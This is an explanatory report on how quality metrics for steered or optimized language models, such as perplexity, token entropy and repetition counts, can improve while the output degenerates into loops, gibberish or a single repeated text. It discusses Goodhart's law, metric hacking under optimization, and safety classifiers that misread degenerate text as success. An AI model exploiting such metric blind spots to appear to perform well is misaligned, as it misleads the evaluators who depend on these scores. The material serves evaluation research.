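# Quality metrics that improve when a steered or optimized language model degenerates

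## Steering, optimization and the ways a model's output degenerates

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its internal activations as it runs, while fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change its weights. Any of these methods can push a model so far that it stops producing usable text, and some of the metrics researchers use to check the result improve when that happens.

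Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, steered a small model toward the concept "carrot", and it wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" repeatedly. The text is worthless as writing, but it looks like excellent evidence that the steering worked because it is only about carrots. One of the study's automatic scores measures how close a text is in meaning to the word "carrot", with a maximum of 1. A passage explaining that carrots are a source of beta-carotene scored 0.54, while "carrots are carrot" repeated many times scored 0.60.

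### How steering changes the next word

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a number s(z), called a logit, for every token z in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p(z) = exp(s(z)) / Σ exp(s(k)), where the sum runs over every token k in the vocabulary.

The software picks the next token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The model's output therefore becomes part of its input, and a phrase that has just appeared twice is more likely to appear a third time.

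Between input and output the text passes through a stack of layers. At each layer the model represents each token as a long list of numbers, the activation h. Steering picks a layer and replaces h with

h' = h + αv.

Here v is the steering vector, a list of numbers as long as h that stands for a direction such as "more about carrots", and α is the steering strength, a single number that sets how far to push. At α = 0 nothing changes, and a negative α pushes the other way. A common recipe for v, as Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, describe it, is to run the model on one set of prompts that shows the property and another that doesn't, average the activations within each set, and subtract. (The carrot loop came from a variant that passes h through a linear map instead of adding a vector.)

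Why would a bigger α produce a loop? Suppose the steering happens just before the output, so that each token's logit rises or falls in a straight line with α. Take an invented vocabulary of three tokens, and let each unit of α add 2 to the logit of "carrot", 1.5 to that of "vegetable" and nothing to that of "the". The softmax then gives these probabilities:

| Steering strength α | "the" | "vegetable" | "carrot" |
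|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| 2 | 41% | 35% | 24% |
| 4 | 2% | 34% | 64% |
| 8 | below 0.01% | 7% | 93% |

At a steering strength of α = 2, the model talks about vegetables and can still form a sentence. At α = 8, it no longer produces the word "the". Even the probability of "vegetable", which the steering favors, rises and then falls as α increases, because "carrot" gains faster. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds in a simplified transformer. Most tokens rise to a peak and then decline, while the few most strongly tied to the concept keep climbing until they hold nearly all the probability. Real models have further layers between the intervention and the logits, so their logits don't change linearly with α, but experiments on eleven language models matched the predictions. The peak also occurs at a different α for different prompts, so a strength that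 works for one prompt may ruin the output for another.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the stored numbers used to compute h. In supervised fine-tuning, a training program runs example texts through the model and adjusts the weights to make each next token in them more probable. In training against a score, the model writes its own answers. A person, software that checks the answers, or a reward model (a model trained on human preferences) scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If gibberish gets a high score, this training makes gibberish more likely.

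### Kinds of degenerate output

Degenerate output here means text that is no longer useful to a reader. Its forms differ in how much output a person has to read before noticing the problem. The examples below are invented, except for the repeated "contentment" and the skating passage.

| Kind | Example | What a reader needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition loop | "contentment contentment" and so on | One output |
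| Gibberish | "river of the under seven hostly, which lamp" | One output |
| Empty or very short text | "…" | One output |
| Fluent text that ignores the request | Asked to narrate a conflict, the model describes a skating sport | One output and its prompt |
| Constant answer | "Yes, that is correct." to every question | Answers to several different questions |
| Collapse across outputs | Twenty requests for a story bring twenty tales of a lonely lighthouse keeper | Several outputs |

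The same steering procedure can make one model loop and another produce gibberish. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) steered nine small models toward emotions such as happiness and desperation. At high steering strength, the two Gemma 3 models repeated words, while the Llama and Qwen models produced incoherent text, which in Qwen's case included stray Chinese tokens. Model family predicted the type of failure better than model size did.

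A loop can involve several words rather than one repeated word, and simple rules can miss it. *Perturbation, Not Provenance* (2026), a study of steering as a way to watermark text, reports that a model steered toward formality wrote "The singular and singularly singular singular and singularly singular" and continued in the same way. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) uses a detector that flags a text if it is shorter than 20 characters, if one word occurs six or more times in a row, or if one character occurs 21 or more times in a row. The words quoted above would pass all three tests, since none of them occurs more than twice in a row.

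Very short outputs are easy to see individually, but an average can hide them. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that a 27-billion-parameter model under strong steering produced repeated markers or almost no text.

Steering often damages a model's output before the text visibly degenerates. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered thirteen models as they summarized articles and dialogues, and saw two stages. First, the models invented facts that suited the steering. A model steered toward positive sentiment, for example, would add happy events missing from the source. At higher strengths, the summaries turned into loops of words associated with the steering direction. Larger models tolerated stronger steering. A summary from the first stage reads well, so readers need the source to catch the invented facts.

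Long texts can degenerate in other ways. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), a model wrote long passages in the style of Joseph Conrad, with steering used to keep the storm on a set course along the Beaufort wind scale. The narrative drifted, the language lost coherence, or the model slipped into its chat assistant role mid-passage. In one set of runs, a second language model acting as judge flagged 65% of passages as degenerate under fixed-strength steering, 50% with no steering, and 44% when a prompt replaced steering. A count of degenerate outputs under steering therefore needs to be compared with the count for the unsteered model.

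The constant answer and the collapse across outputs are harder to detect, because each output may be fine on its own. "Yes, that is correct" is a good reply to many questions. Some sameness is also expected from the intervention, since twenty texts about carrots will resemble one another even when all are well written.

### Two questions, answered by proxy

An intervention's target effect is the change it is meant to produce, such as more talk of carrots or fewer toxic remarks. Any other change it causes is a side effect. Evaluators have to check for both. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) distinguishes between a steering direction's "self-effect" on the behavior it was derived from and its "cross-effects" on all other behaviors.

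*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test suite that measures steering's effect on the target concept separately from its side effects. A language model grades how clearly each response expresses the concept, from 0 to 2. The suite measures side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to misuse. Each side effect is the unsteered model's score minus the steered model's score on the same prompts, so a positive number means damage. Across the 23 methods compared, the target effect and side effects generally rose together as steering strength increased. A side-effect metric that fails to detect damage therefore does the most harm at the settings with the strongest target effect.

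Each of these numbers is a proxy score, used because quality itself takes too much work to measure or is too vague to define. Macocco and colleagues, for example, had hundreds of thousands of texts to grade and rated about 1,400 by hand. Vagueness is the more serious problem. Maier, Maier and David (2025) point out in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that human preferences depend on context and leave many edge cases unstated, so any explicit formula for them leaves something out. A reward model learned from human judgments has the same problem.

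Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The familiar wording comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, turn the adage into mathematics. They write the measure as

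M = G + ξ,

where G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy between goal and measure. Keeping only candidates with a high M selects for a high G, but it selects for a high ξ as well. Which of the two wins depends on how often each takes extreme values. If ξ follows a normal distribution, the score remains informative far up the ranking. If extreme discrepancies are common enough, M and G become negatively correlated among the top scorers, and pushing M higher makes G worse. They call this the strong form of the law; in the weak form, further pushing is merely useless. The strong form can arise even when the proxy looks superb. By their rough estimate for such heavy-tailed discrepancies, a proxy that correlates with the goal at 0.99 overall can already mislead someone who picks fewer than the top 14% of candidates. Picking the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995.

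That estimate assumes that ξ is independent of G. A carrot loop violates this assumption because the same repetition ruins the sentence and raises the score. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption. In one of its cases, large discrepancies occur together with low values of the goal, and the goal then falls toward its minimum as the measure rises. In the normally distributed case, the goal keeps rising even as its correlation with the measure fades to zero. Nobody has a formula for G, so an evaluator can't tell in advance which case applies.

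Steering doesn't itself optimize a metric, but researchers usually try a range of strengths and keep the one that scores best, which is a mild form of optimization. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, separates "regressional" Goodhart, where proxy and goal correlate imperfectly, from "extremal" Goodhart, where optimization leaves the range in which they correlated at all. A large α can leave that range without any optimization, because people check their fluency and topic scores on more or less normal prose, and a model steered at high strength doesn't write normal prose. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly says that strong optimization during training moves a model toward outputs that were rare in the evaluator's own training data, where superficial signs of quality largely determine the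 score.

### Noisy metrics and metrics that move the wrong way

This report covers metrics that improve, over some range, as the text gets worse. Evaluating more outputs with such a metric only shrinks the error bars around a false conclusion. A noisy metric, by contrast, misjudges individual texts but still falls on average as the text gets worse, so evaluating more outputs corrects for the noise.

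Whether a metric rises or falls when a model degenerates depends on the kind of breakdown as well as on the metric. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for another language model to predict, and researchers usually read a lower value as better. In Jeong's experiments, between the weakest and the strongest steering, a Llama model's output became incoherent and its perplexity rose from 28.7 to 1,252.9, while a Gemma 3 model's output became repetitive and its perplexity fell from 60.5 to 19.6. An evaluator with a perplexity limit would have correctly rejected the first model but recorded the second as improved.

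Safety researchers can mistake degenerate text for a real result. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) warns that guard models, which automatically classify outputs as harmful or harmless, may count degenerate text as successful steering. It compares two versions of an intervention. One produced a coherent harmful response, while the other produced degenerate text of a kind that automated evaluation can still mark as steered. Braun and colleagues found a similar problem when they steered summaries toward toxicity. Toxicity scores rose only at steering strengths that also ruined the summaries, often reducing them to repeated toxic words. Steering had mostly damaged the model's ability to write a summary, although someone looking only at the scores could conclude that it had overcome the model's safety training.

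The opposite error is more dangerous because it looks like success. If a developer steers a model away from giving instructions for weapons, the rate of dangerous answers could drop to zero because the steering worked as intended, or because the model can no longer give instructions for anything.

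## Measuring readability with perplexity

Researchers who make a model safer or more cheerful have to show that it can still write fluently. In steering research, they usually use perplexity, which Macocco and colleagues call the de facto standard check on fluency. It requires few resources, needs no human readers and works on any text. But perplexity also tends to improve when a model gets stuck repeating itself, as Jeong's Gemma 3 model did.

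### Output perplexity and held-out perplexity

Perplexity summarizes how much probability a model, reading a text one token at a time, gave to each token that came next. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)),

where the sum runs over all T tokens and log is the natural logarithm. The quantity −log p is the model's surprise at one token, in units called nats. A token with probability 0.9 costs 0.1 nats, one with probability 0.1 costs 2.3, and one with probability 0.001 costs 6.9. Perplexity takes the average cost and turns it back into a number of options. A value of 10 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it faced ten equally likely tokens. The lowest possible value is 1, for a text that the model predicted with certainty.

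The formula applies to any text and any language model, and evaluators use it in two ways. For output perplexity, the changed model generates the text, and either an unrelated model or the original model without steering scores it. For held-out perplexity, the changed model scores text written by people.

A model can lower its output perplexity by writing more predictable text, such as a loop. This doesn't lower its held-out perplexity, which is computed on text the model didn't write. The tendency that produces the loop usually raises held-out perplexity. In the earlier invented example of steering with a three-word vocabulary, strong steering gave "the" a probability below 0.01%. Each "the" in a human text would then add more than 9.2 nats to the model's total loss, and "the" is very common in human text.

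The claim "perplexity stayed at 11" can mean two different things, depending on which text was measured.

### Why loops are easy to predict

Suppose a model writes a four-token phrase five times in a row. The scoring model gives each token a probability of 0.05 the first time and 0.9 in every repeat. The total surprise is 4 × 3.0 + 16 × 0.105, or about 13.7 nats, which is 0.68 nats per token and a perplexity of about 2. A sensible sentence whose tokens have a geometric mean probability of 0.1 has a perplexity of 10, which is five times worse. If the loop continues to 100 tokens, its perplexity drops to 1.25.

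In 2019, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues reported in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that searching for the most probable continuation produces text that is bland, incoherent or stuck in loops. In some cases, each repeat made the next more probable. They proposed picking tokens partly at random from among the likely ones instead.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured that feedback in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They repeated a sentence 100 times, fed the result to a model with 750 million parameters and tracked how the probability of each token changed from one repeat to the next. After one repeat, more than 90% of tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. The probabilities kept rising with nearly every repeat until they levelled off. They rose even when the sentence was made of random words from the vocabulary, although they rose faster for ordinary sentences.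 Gibberish can therefore also have a low perplexity if the model keeps repeating it.

Why models loop is less settled. Whole sentences almost never repeat back to back in human writing (the rate in the training articles was 0.02%), so the model can't simply be imitating loops it has read. Xu and colleagues suggest that it learns to copy what followed a phrase last time, which is often a good guess because names and set phrases recur in long documents. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, put more weight on the training data. They found that repetition in the data correlated strongly with loops in the output, and that loops became much rarer when they trained models with some of the attention to repeated words removed. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which reviews these explanations and work on the internal mechanics of repetition, concludes that loops are not solely a fault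 in how software picks tokens.

The scorer is also a language model and also assigns high probability to repeated text, so a loop produced by one model looks highly probable to another. An independent scorer removes a different bias, that a model tends to assign high probability to its own phrasing, but it doesn't remove this one. *Perturbation, Not Provenance* includes a direct test. One set of steered outputs, some of them loops, had 1.15 times the perplexity of normal text when the original model scored them, and 1.13 times when an unrelated, larger model did.

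### Output perplexity compared with judged fluency

If loops were rare, output perplexity might still be a decent overall measure of fluency. Macocco and colleagues ran the broadest check of this. They tested three sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, each before and after training to follow instructions. They used prompting, fine-tuning and three kinds of activation steering to try to make every model write about each of 60 concepts, such as carrots, socks, golf and the color blue.

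Each of 48 combinations of model and method produced 1,000 texts of up to 100 tokens in reply to generic requests such as "Tell a story". A separate model computed the perplexity of each text, and a judge, whose ratings agreed reasonably well with the researchers' own, graded its fluency from 0 to 2. The researchers averaged both measures for each combination and found a rank correlation of 0 between them, where −1 would have meant that lower perplexity always went with better fluency.

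Some of their examples show how this can happen:

| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", repeated | 4.29 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and beta-carotene | 5.15 |
| A sentence about London's financial district and population | 14.41 |
| The opening of a tale about a young rabbit | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

The only broken text has the best perplexity score, and a grammatical question has the worst. The question scores badly partly because it puts "carrot" in an unusual place and partly because it is so short. The first few tokens of any text are hard to predict, and a seven-word question has few other tokens to average them with. Good writing from fine-tuned models also scored badly. One of them described a sound as "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer", which is better writing than most of what the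 steered models produced but harder to predict.

A much simpler measure, the type-token ratio, did better. It is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" has six different words out of ten, for a ratio of 0.6. If the model writes the sentence ten times, the text still has only six different words, but out of a hundred, so the ratio falls to 0.06. Across the same 48 averages, the type-token ratio had a rank correlation of 0.81 with judged fluency.

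That result may not generalize. The steering methods in the study mostly damaged text by repeating the concept, and the judge's instructions listed repetition as a fault, so a measure of repetition was bound to do well. Macocco and colleagues doubt that the ratio would be sensitive enough for future methods that harm fluency in subtler ways. The ratio also fails completely on gibberish. "River of the under seven hostly, which lamp" has eight words, all different, so it gets a perfect ratio of 1.

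Output perplexity and a measure of the target effect can both improve on the same broken text. Ahmed (2026), in *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, steered a small model toward the style of *Don Quixote* by adjusting its logits. Without steering, the model continued a prompt about a life-changing moment with a readable scene between two friends, at a perplexity of 1.9. With medium-strength steering, it wrote repeatedly about rain on the skin and salt on the lips, at a perplexity of 1.4. The repetitive text's style score, its perplexity under a simple model of Cervantes' prose, also improved, from 784 to 393. Someone judging by these two scores would have thought the steered text was both more fluent and more like *Don Quixote*.

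### Averages that hide loops

Evaluators usually average perplexity over hundreds of texts, so a modest share of repetitive loops, which have low perplexity, can offset the high perplexity of other damaged texts.

Suppose that an unsteered model's outputs cost the scorer 2.4 nats a token on average, for a perplexity of 11.0. After steering, 90 of 100 outputs have become clumsier and cost 2.6 nats, which is a perplexity of 13.5. The other ten are loops that cost 0.3 nats. If all outputs are equally long, the pooled average is

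0.9 × 2.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 2.37 nats,

or a perplexity of 10.7. Every one of the steered outputs is worse than before, and the average has improved.

The method of averaging also affects whether the model looks better or worse than the original. Loops often run until the software cuts them off, so they tend to be longer than normal texts, which end by themselves. If the ten loops are twice as long as the other outputs and the evaluator pools all tokens, perplexity falls further, to 8.9. If the evaluator instead computes a perplexity for each output and averages the 100 values, the result is 12.3. The median output has a perplexity of 13.5.

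Average perplexity can also mislead, because a few gibberish outputs can dominate the average. In Ahmed's experiments, one story written under strong steering had a perplexity of 2.1, while the average over twenty prompts at the same strength exceeded 1,500, and neither number describes a typical output.

*Perturbation, Not Provenance* shows that a reasonable-looking perplexity limit can miss repetition loops. The study treated an operating point as usable if its outputs had at most about 1.15 times the perplexity of unsteered text. A small Qwen model steered toward formality had a ratio of 1.15 and seemed to beat the established method on the study's main measure, but one in ten of its completions had collapsed into a repetition loop.

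Other settings of the same model brought perplexity below normal. Weaker steering toward formal or complex language gave ratios between 0.72 and 0.90. These texts weren't broken. The model had shifted toward more generic phrasing, which any scorer finds easier to predict. That is still a side effect, and an evaluator who only worries about high perplexity would record it as a gain. The study therefore measures distance in both directions:

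d = |log(perplexity of steered text / perplexity of unsteered text)|.

A ratio of 1 gives d = 0, and halving or doubling the perplexity gives the same d. The generic text with a ratio of 0.72 has d = 0.33, so it now scores as degraded.

However, the operating point with the loops has d = 0.14, which is closer to normal by this measure than the generic but readable text. The measure averages outputs on a two-sided scale, and the loops and the other outputs moved the average in opposite directions. The study therefore had to add a separate rule that counts repetition.

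### What held-out perplexity misses

A model can't improve its held-out perplexity by looping, and this metric catches many broken models. But it tests whether a model can predict the next word of a text that a person has written well so far, so it can miss a model that fails when it has to continue its own text, as it does in use.

That difference matters especially for loops, because a loop starts once the model has repeated itself, and human text almost never contains such repetition. Changing how the software picks tokens can also turn readable output into loops without changing the probabilities the model assigns to the held-out text, so held-out perplexity stays the same.

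Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on artificial loops and penalized it for predicting another repeat. Its output became much less repetitive, and its held-out perplexity did not get worse. So two models can predict human text about equally well even though one is far more prone to loops.

A second weakness comes from averaging over tokens. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove that a model can give a wrong answer with almost no increase in perplexity. Their task is to copy a string of zeros and ones. Suppose, for example, that a model correctly and confidently copies a string of zeros, however long it is. If one digit of a very long string is changed to a one, the model still outputs all zeros, because in most current transformer designs changing one token of a very long input hardly changes the output. The wrong digit may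 add a lot of surprise, but the amount is limited, and perplexity averages it over the whole string.

If a model assigns the correct digit a probability of 0.999 at 999 of 1,000 positions and 0.001 at the one it gets wrong, its perplexity is 1.008. As the string gets longer, perplexity can approach the perfect score of 1 while the answer stays wrong. Tests on a small purpose-built model and on Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters followed the predicted trend, though the Gemma results were noisy. Similarly, an intervention that makes a model mispredict one name or one "not" in each long document could pass a perplexity check on held-out text.

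Perplexity also mixes up how often a model is right with how sure it is. Veličković and colleagues analyze a simple case in which a model chooses between two answers and always has the same confidence c in its choice. If it is right in a share a of cases, then

log perplexity = −a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c).

Three invented models show the consequence:

| Accuracy | Confidence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
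| 80% | 80% | 1.65 |
| 90% | 60% | 1.74 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 2.00 |

The least accurate of the three models has the best perplexity. One of the others is underconfident, and the other assigns probabilities near 1 to its wrong predictions, which greatly raises its perplexity. Steering and fine-tuning both change how sharply a model concentrates its probabilities, so held-out perplexity can change for reasons that have little to do with the model's accuracy.

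Veličković and colleagues trained a model to say whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, saving a copy every 100 training steps. On new strings of the lengths used in training (up to 16 digits), log perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94 across the copies, close to the ideal of −1. On strings of 128 digits the correlation was positive, and the copy with the best accuracy had one of the worst perplexities. The experiment is small and artificial, but it suggests that held-out text should resemble the material the model will handle. A good perplexity on encyclopedia articles may not mean much for a model that will write code or medical advice.

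### Counting repetition directly

The most reliable way to find loops is to look for repeated sequences of words. The rule in *Perturbation, Not Provenance* uses 4-grams, which are runs of four consecutive words. It discards an operating point if more than 5% of its completions are empty or have fewer than half of their 4-grams unique. On the Qwen model, this removed the formality setting with the loops and one other setting. On a Llama model, it removed nothing that the perplexity limits hadn't already excluded.

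The rule works on loops of many lengths. If a loop of k words fills an output of N words, the output contains at most k different 4-grams out of N − 3. Xu and colleagues show a model that kept writing "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands." A detector that looks for one word several times in a row would miss this loop, as it would the "singular" loop quoted earlier. Ten copies of the 13-word sentence, however, contain only 13 different 4-grams out of 127, or about 10%.

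The rule also has gaps. Suppose the first 60 words of a 100-word output are normal and the last 40 are all "carrot". The output passes because 61 of its 97 4-grams (63%) are distinct. Applying the rule to the last part of each output, or to a sliding window, would catch such late loops. Outputs of fewer than four words have no 4-grams and need to be counted separately.

Shorter word sequences give a more sensitive but less specific signal. Braun and colleagues measured the share of distinct word pairs in summaries while steering a model toward simpler or more complex language. A language model separately graded the fluency of 250 summaries at each setting. The two measures mostly fell together. Between no steering and a strength of 2 toward simple language, the share of distinct pairs dropped from 0.93 to 0.53 and the fluency grade from 0.98 to 0.45. But at a strength of 0.5, the share had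 dropped to 0.88 while the grade had risen slightly to 0.99. Simple language uses a smaller vocabulary and repeats more of it, which doesn't harm the reader.

An evaluator should run any repetition count on the unsteered model as well, because song lyrics, tables and code legitimately contain repetition. A cutoff that suits short stories may wrongly flag half of them.

Another check compares a text with a shuffled copy of itself. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, propose it for texts that explain an AI system's predictions, having found that empty, tautological text could match or beat real explanations on standard metrics. They put the sentences in random order and compute

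(perplexity when shuffled − perplexity in order) / perplexity in order.

Shuffling the sentences should make a connected account much harder to predict, but should have little effect on a list of loosely related facts. A loop of one sentence doesn't change, so it scores exactly 0. Brevity and repetition can improve plain perplexity, but they can't improve this score on their own because the original and shuffled versions have the same length and the same words. A good list will also score low, so the check suits stories and arguments better than recipes.

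### Setting limits on perplexity

Perplexity is more useful when an evaluator computes it for each output and looks at the whole distribution. The evaluator can first score outputs from the unsteered model, using the same prompts, length limit, decoding method and scorer as for the changed model, and find the range that contains, say, 98% of the scores. The report on the changed model should give the share of its outputs that score below this range and the share that score above it, along with the median perplexity and the share that a repetition count flags.

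In the invented example with ten loops, the pooled perplexity moved from 11.0 to 10.7, which would be within any two-sided limit on the average. If the limits applied to individual outputs instead, the ten loops, with a perplexity of about 1.35, would almost certainly fall below the range. The median of 13.5 would show that the other outputs had become less predictable.

A very low or very high perplexity is a reason to read a text, but there may be nothing wrong with it. Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, searched the ordinary output of a 6.9-billion-parameter model for stretches of six tokens that each had a probability of at least 0.9. They found 4,701 of them in the replies to 800 prompts. About a fifth repeated part of the prompt, and others were stock phrases, legal boilerplate or passages the model had memorized.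 At the high-perplexity end, some stretches that looked improbable out of context made perfect sense.

Perplexity is still useful for some tasks. Macocco and colleagues think it may still suit comparing models rather than judging individual texts. Held-out perplexity on familiar kinds of text can quickly reveal that fine-tuning has damaged a model in general. Output perplexity is also good at detecting gibberish that repetition counts miss, since a stream of unrelated words may never repeat a 4-gram. In *Perturbation, Not Provenance*, steering the Qwen model in a random direction raised its perplexity to 5,834 times the normal level, an increase too large for a few loops to hide in the average.

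## Measuring whether outputs differ from one another

A model that answers every story request with the same well-written story can pass a perplexity check and a repetition count, because both measure one text at a time. An evaluator can detect this collapse only by comparing outputs with each other.

Much of the clearest work on this problem concerns diffusion language models, which start from blanks or random noise and fill in many tokens at once over a series of steps, instead of writing from left to right. These models can reach the same text by an enormous number of routes, so developers can't compute the exact probability a model assigns to a given human text. They can compute a bound on held-out perplexity, but *Generative Frontiers* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2026) points out that the bound is loose by a different and unknown amount for each kind of model. Most comparisons therefore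 use output perplexity, which scores the model's own samples, usually with GPT-2 Large.

### Why a single repeated text gets the best perplexity

Let G(x) be the probability that the generator writes text x, and R(x) the probability that the scorer gives to the same text. The scorer's average surprise at the generator's texts, called the cross-entropy, is

H×(G, R) = Σ G(x) · (−log R(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible texts. Output perplexity is the exponential of this quantity divided by the number of tokens in a text. To see what a low value rewards, split the surprise into two parts,

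−log R(x) = −log G(x) + log(G(x) / R(x)),

and average each part over the generator's texts:

H×(G, R) = H(G) + KL(G‖R).

The entropy H(G) measures how varied the generator's texts are and is zero if the generator always writes the same one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(G‖R) measures how far the generator's probabilities are from the scorer's and is zero only if they match. A generator can therefore lower its perplexity by moving closer to the scorer or by becoming less varied, and the score doesn't show which happened.

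Held-out perplexity splits in the same way, but its entropy term is the entropy of the human text. That term is the same for every model tested on the text, so only the mismatch can differ between models.

Suppose, for example, that only three texts exist and the scorer gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Counting each text as a single token, four generators score as follows:

| Generator | Entropy | Mismatch | Output perplexity |
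|---|---|---|---|
| Writes all three texts equally often | 1.10 | 0.07 | 3.22 |
| Copies the scorer's probabilities exactly | 1.03 | 0 | 2.80 |
| Copies the scorer half the time, otherwise writes the first text | 0.73 | 0.13 | 2.37 |
| Always writes the first text | 0 | 0.69 | 2.00 |

The perfect copy scores worse than the generator that writes only one text. This happens with any number of texts, because an average can't be lower than its lowest value. A generator gets the best possible score by always writing the text with the lowest surprise under the scorer. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, also show that each step from a perfect copy toward such a generator improves the score.

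A small loss of variety can lower perplexity substantially. If the mismatch stays the same and entropy falls by δ nats per token, perplexity falls by a factor of exp(δ), so a drop of 0.3 nats cuts it by 26%. Pynadath and colleagues compared three diffusion models at several temperatures (lower temperatures favor likely tokens more strongly). Small temperature changes reversed the ranking, even though every model's spread of words still looked reasonable.

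H(G) can't simply be subtracted, because no one can measure it from the thousand or so samples in a typical test. These samples are usually all different, so the obvious estimate of the entropy is the logarithm of the sample size, whether the model can write a million texts or a trillion.

### Token entropy and the list of 400 tokens

Developers instead report token entropy, which measures how evenly a single text spreads its tokens over the vocabulary:

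Ĥ(x) = −Σ p(w) log p(w),

where p(w) is the share of the text's tokens that are w. A text made of one repeated word scores 0. A text that uses 400 different tokens equally often scores log 400, or 5.99. Real web pages of 1,024 tokens average about 5.4.

Pynadath and colleagues recommend running each model at many temperatures, plotting output perplexity against token entropy, and comparing models where either perplexity or entropy is equal. This is a better test than comparing single settings, but it assumes that a model with higher token entropy also has higher H(G), which they consider a reasonable approximation. Franca and Tong dispute this assumption and built four untrained generators to demonstrate the problem.

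The most striking generator, Periodic-400, writes the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency, starting with the comma and "the", then repeats the list. Every output is the same 1,024 tokens of nonsense. The table compares the four generators with real text and with Plaid, a trained diffusion model. Its last column gives MAUVE, explained below, which compares a whole collection of texts with real ones and has a best value of 1.

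| Source | What it writes | Output perplexity | Token entropy | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real web text | Web pages | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 |
| Plaid | Mostly readable prose | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 |
| Periodic-400 | The 400 most common tokens, in order, again and again | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 |
| Mirror | 512 random common tokens, then the same 512 again | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.006 |
| Phrase bank | Common five-token phrases in random order | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.010 |
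| Top-64 | Random picks from the 64 most common tokens | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.004 |

The trained models in the same comparison had perplexities between 19.3 and 110.5, and all four generators fall within that range. Periodic-400 scores better than all but one of the trained models on perplexity and better than all of them on token entropy.

Periodic-400 gets a low perplexity for the same reason that loops do, since its list repeats about two and a half times in the text. Shorter lists repeat more often and had even lower perplexities, between 4.73 and 7.14, at token entropies typical of trained models. Token entropy doesn't detect the problem because it ignores the order of the tokens and the other outputs. Periodic-400 has a higher token entropy than real text, even though its H(G) is zero.

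The 4-gram rule from the previous section catches some of this. With tokens in place of words, Periodic-400 fails because only 39% of its 4-grams are distinct, but Mirror narrowly passes with 50.1%.

Checking each text individually cannot detect that a model is repeating one good output. In *Open CDLM*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced a collection of real web passages with 1,024 copies of one real passage, chosen because it was easy to predict and used a wide range of words. Output perplexity improved from 14.91 to 6.43, and token entropy improved from 5.436 to 5.735.

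A trained model can show the same pattern as these deliberate constructions. As Franca and Tong increased the number of refinement steps in a diffusion model called CoBit-M, its output perplexity fell, but its texts became more alike and less similar to real text. At 256 steps it had the best perplexity of the twelve trained models and the worst average rank on the measures that compare collections of texts.

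### Two texts are enough

Even with a better score added for each text, a generator that repeats itself can still score well. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) prove in *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* that for any two scores computed on one output at a time, a generator with at most two different outputs can reach any best possible trade-off between them.

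For the proof, we can plot each possible text as a point, with its first score on the horizontal axis and its second on the vertical axis. A generator's average scores are a weighted average of the points for the texts it writes. The averages that generators can achieve fill the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points. From anywhere inside that shape, a small move improves both scores, so the best trade-offs lie on its edge. The edge is made of straight lines that each join two texts, and a generator can reach any place on such a line by writing those two texts in the right proportions.

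Suppose a developer wants the lowest perplexity among generators with an average token entropy of at least 5.4. One very predictable document has a token entropy of 5.2 and a log perplexity of 1.5, and another has a token entropy of 5.6 and a log perplexity of 1.9. A model that writes only these two documents, each half the time, has an average token entropy of 5.4 and a perplexity of 5.5, far lower than that of real text.

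Jiang and colleagues prove a related result for generators that aren't optimal. If all texts have the same length, some mixture of at most three of a generator's texts has exactly the same average perplexity and token entropy as the generator itself. The rubber-band shape on the sheet of paper can be cut into triangles with texts at their corners. The generator's averages fall inside one of these triangles, and the right mixture of the three corner texts has the same averages. So a model that matches real text on both scores may produce only three different texts.

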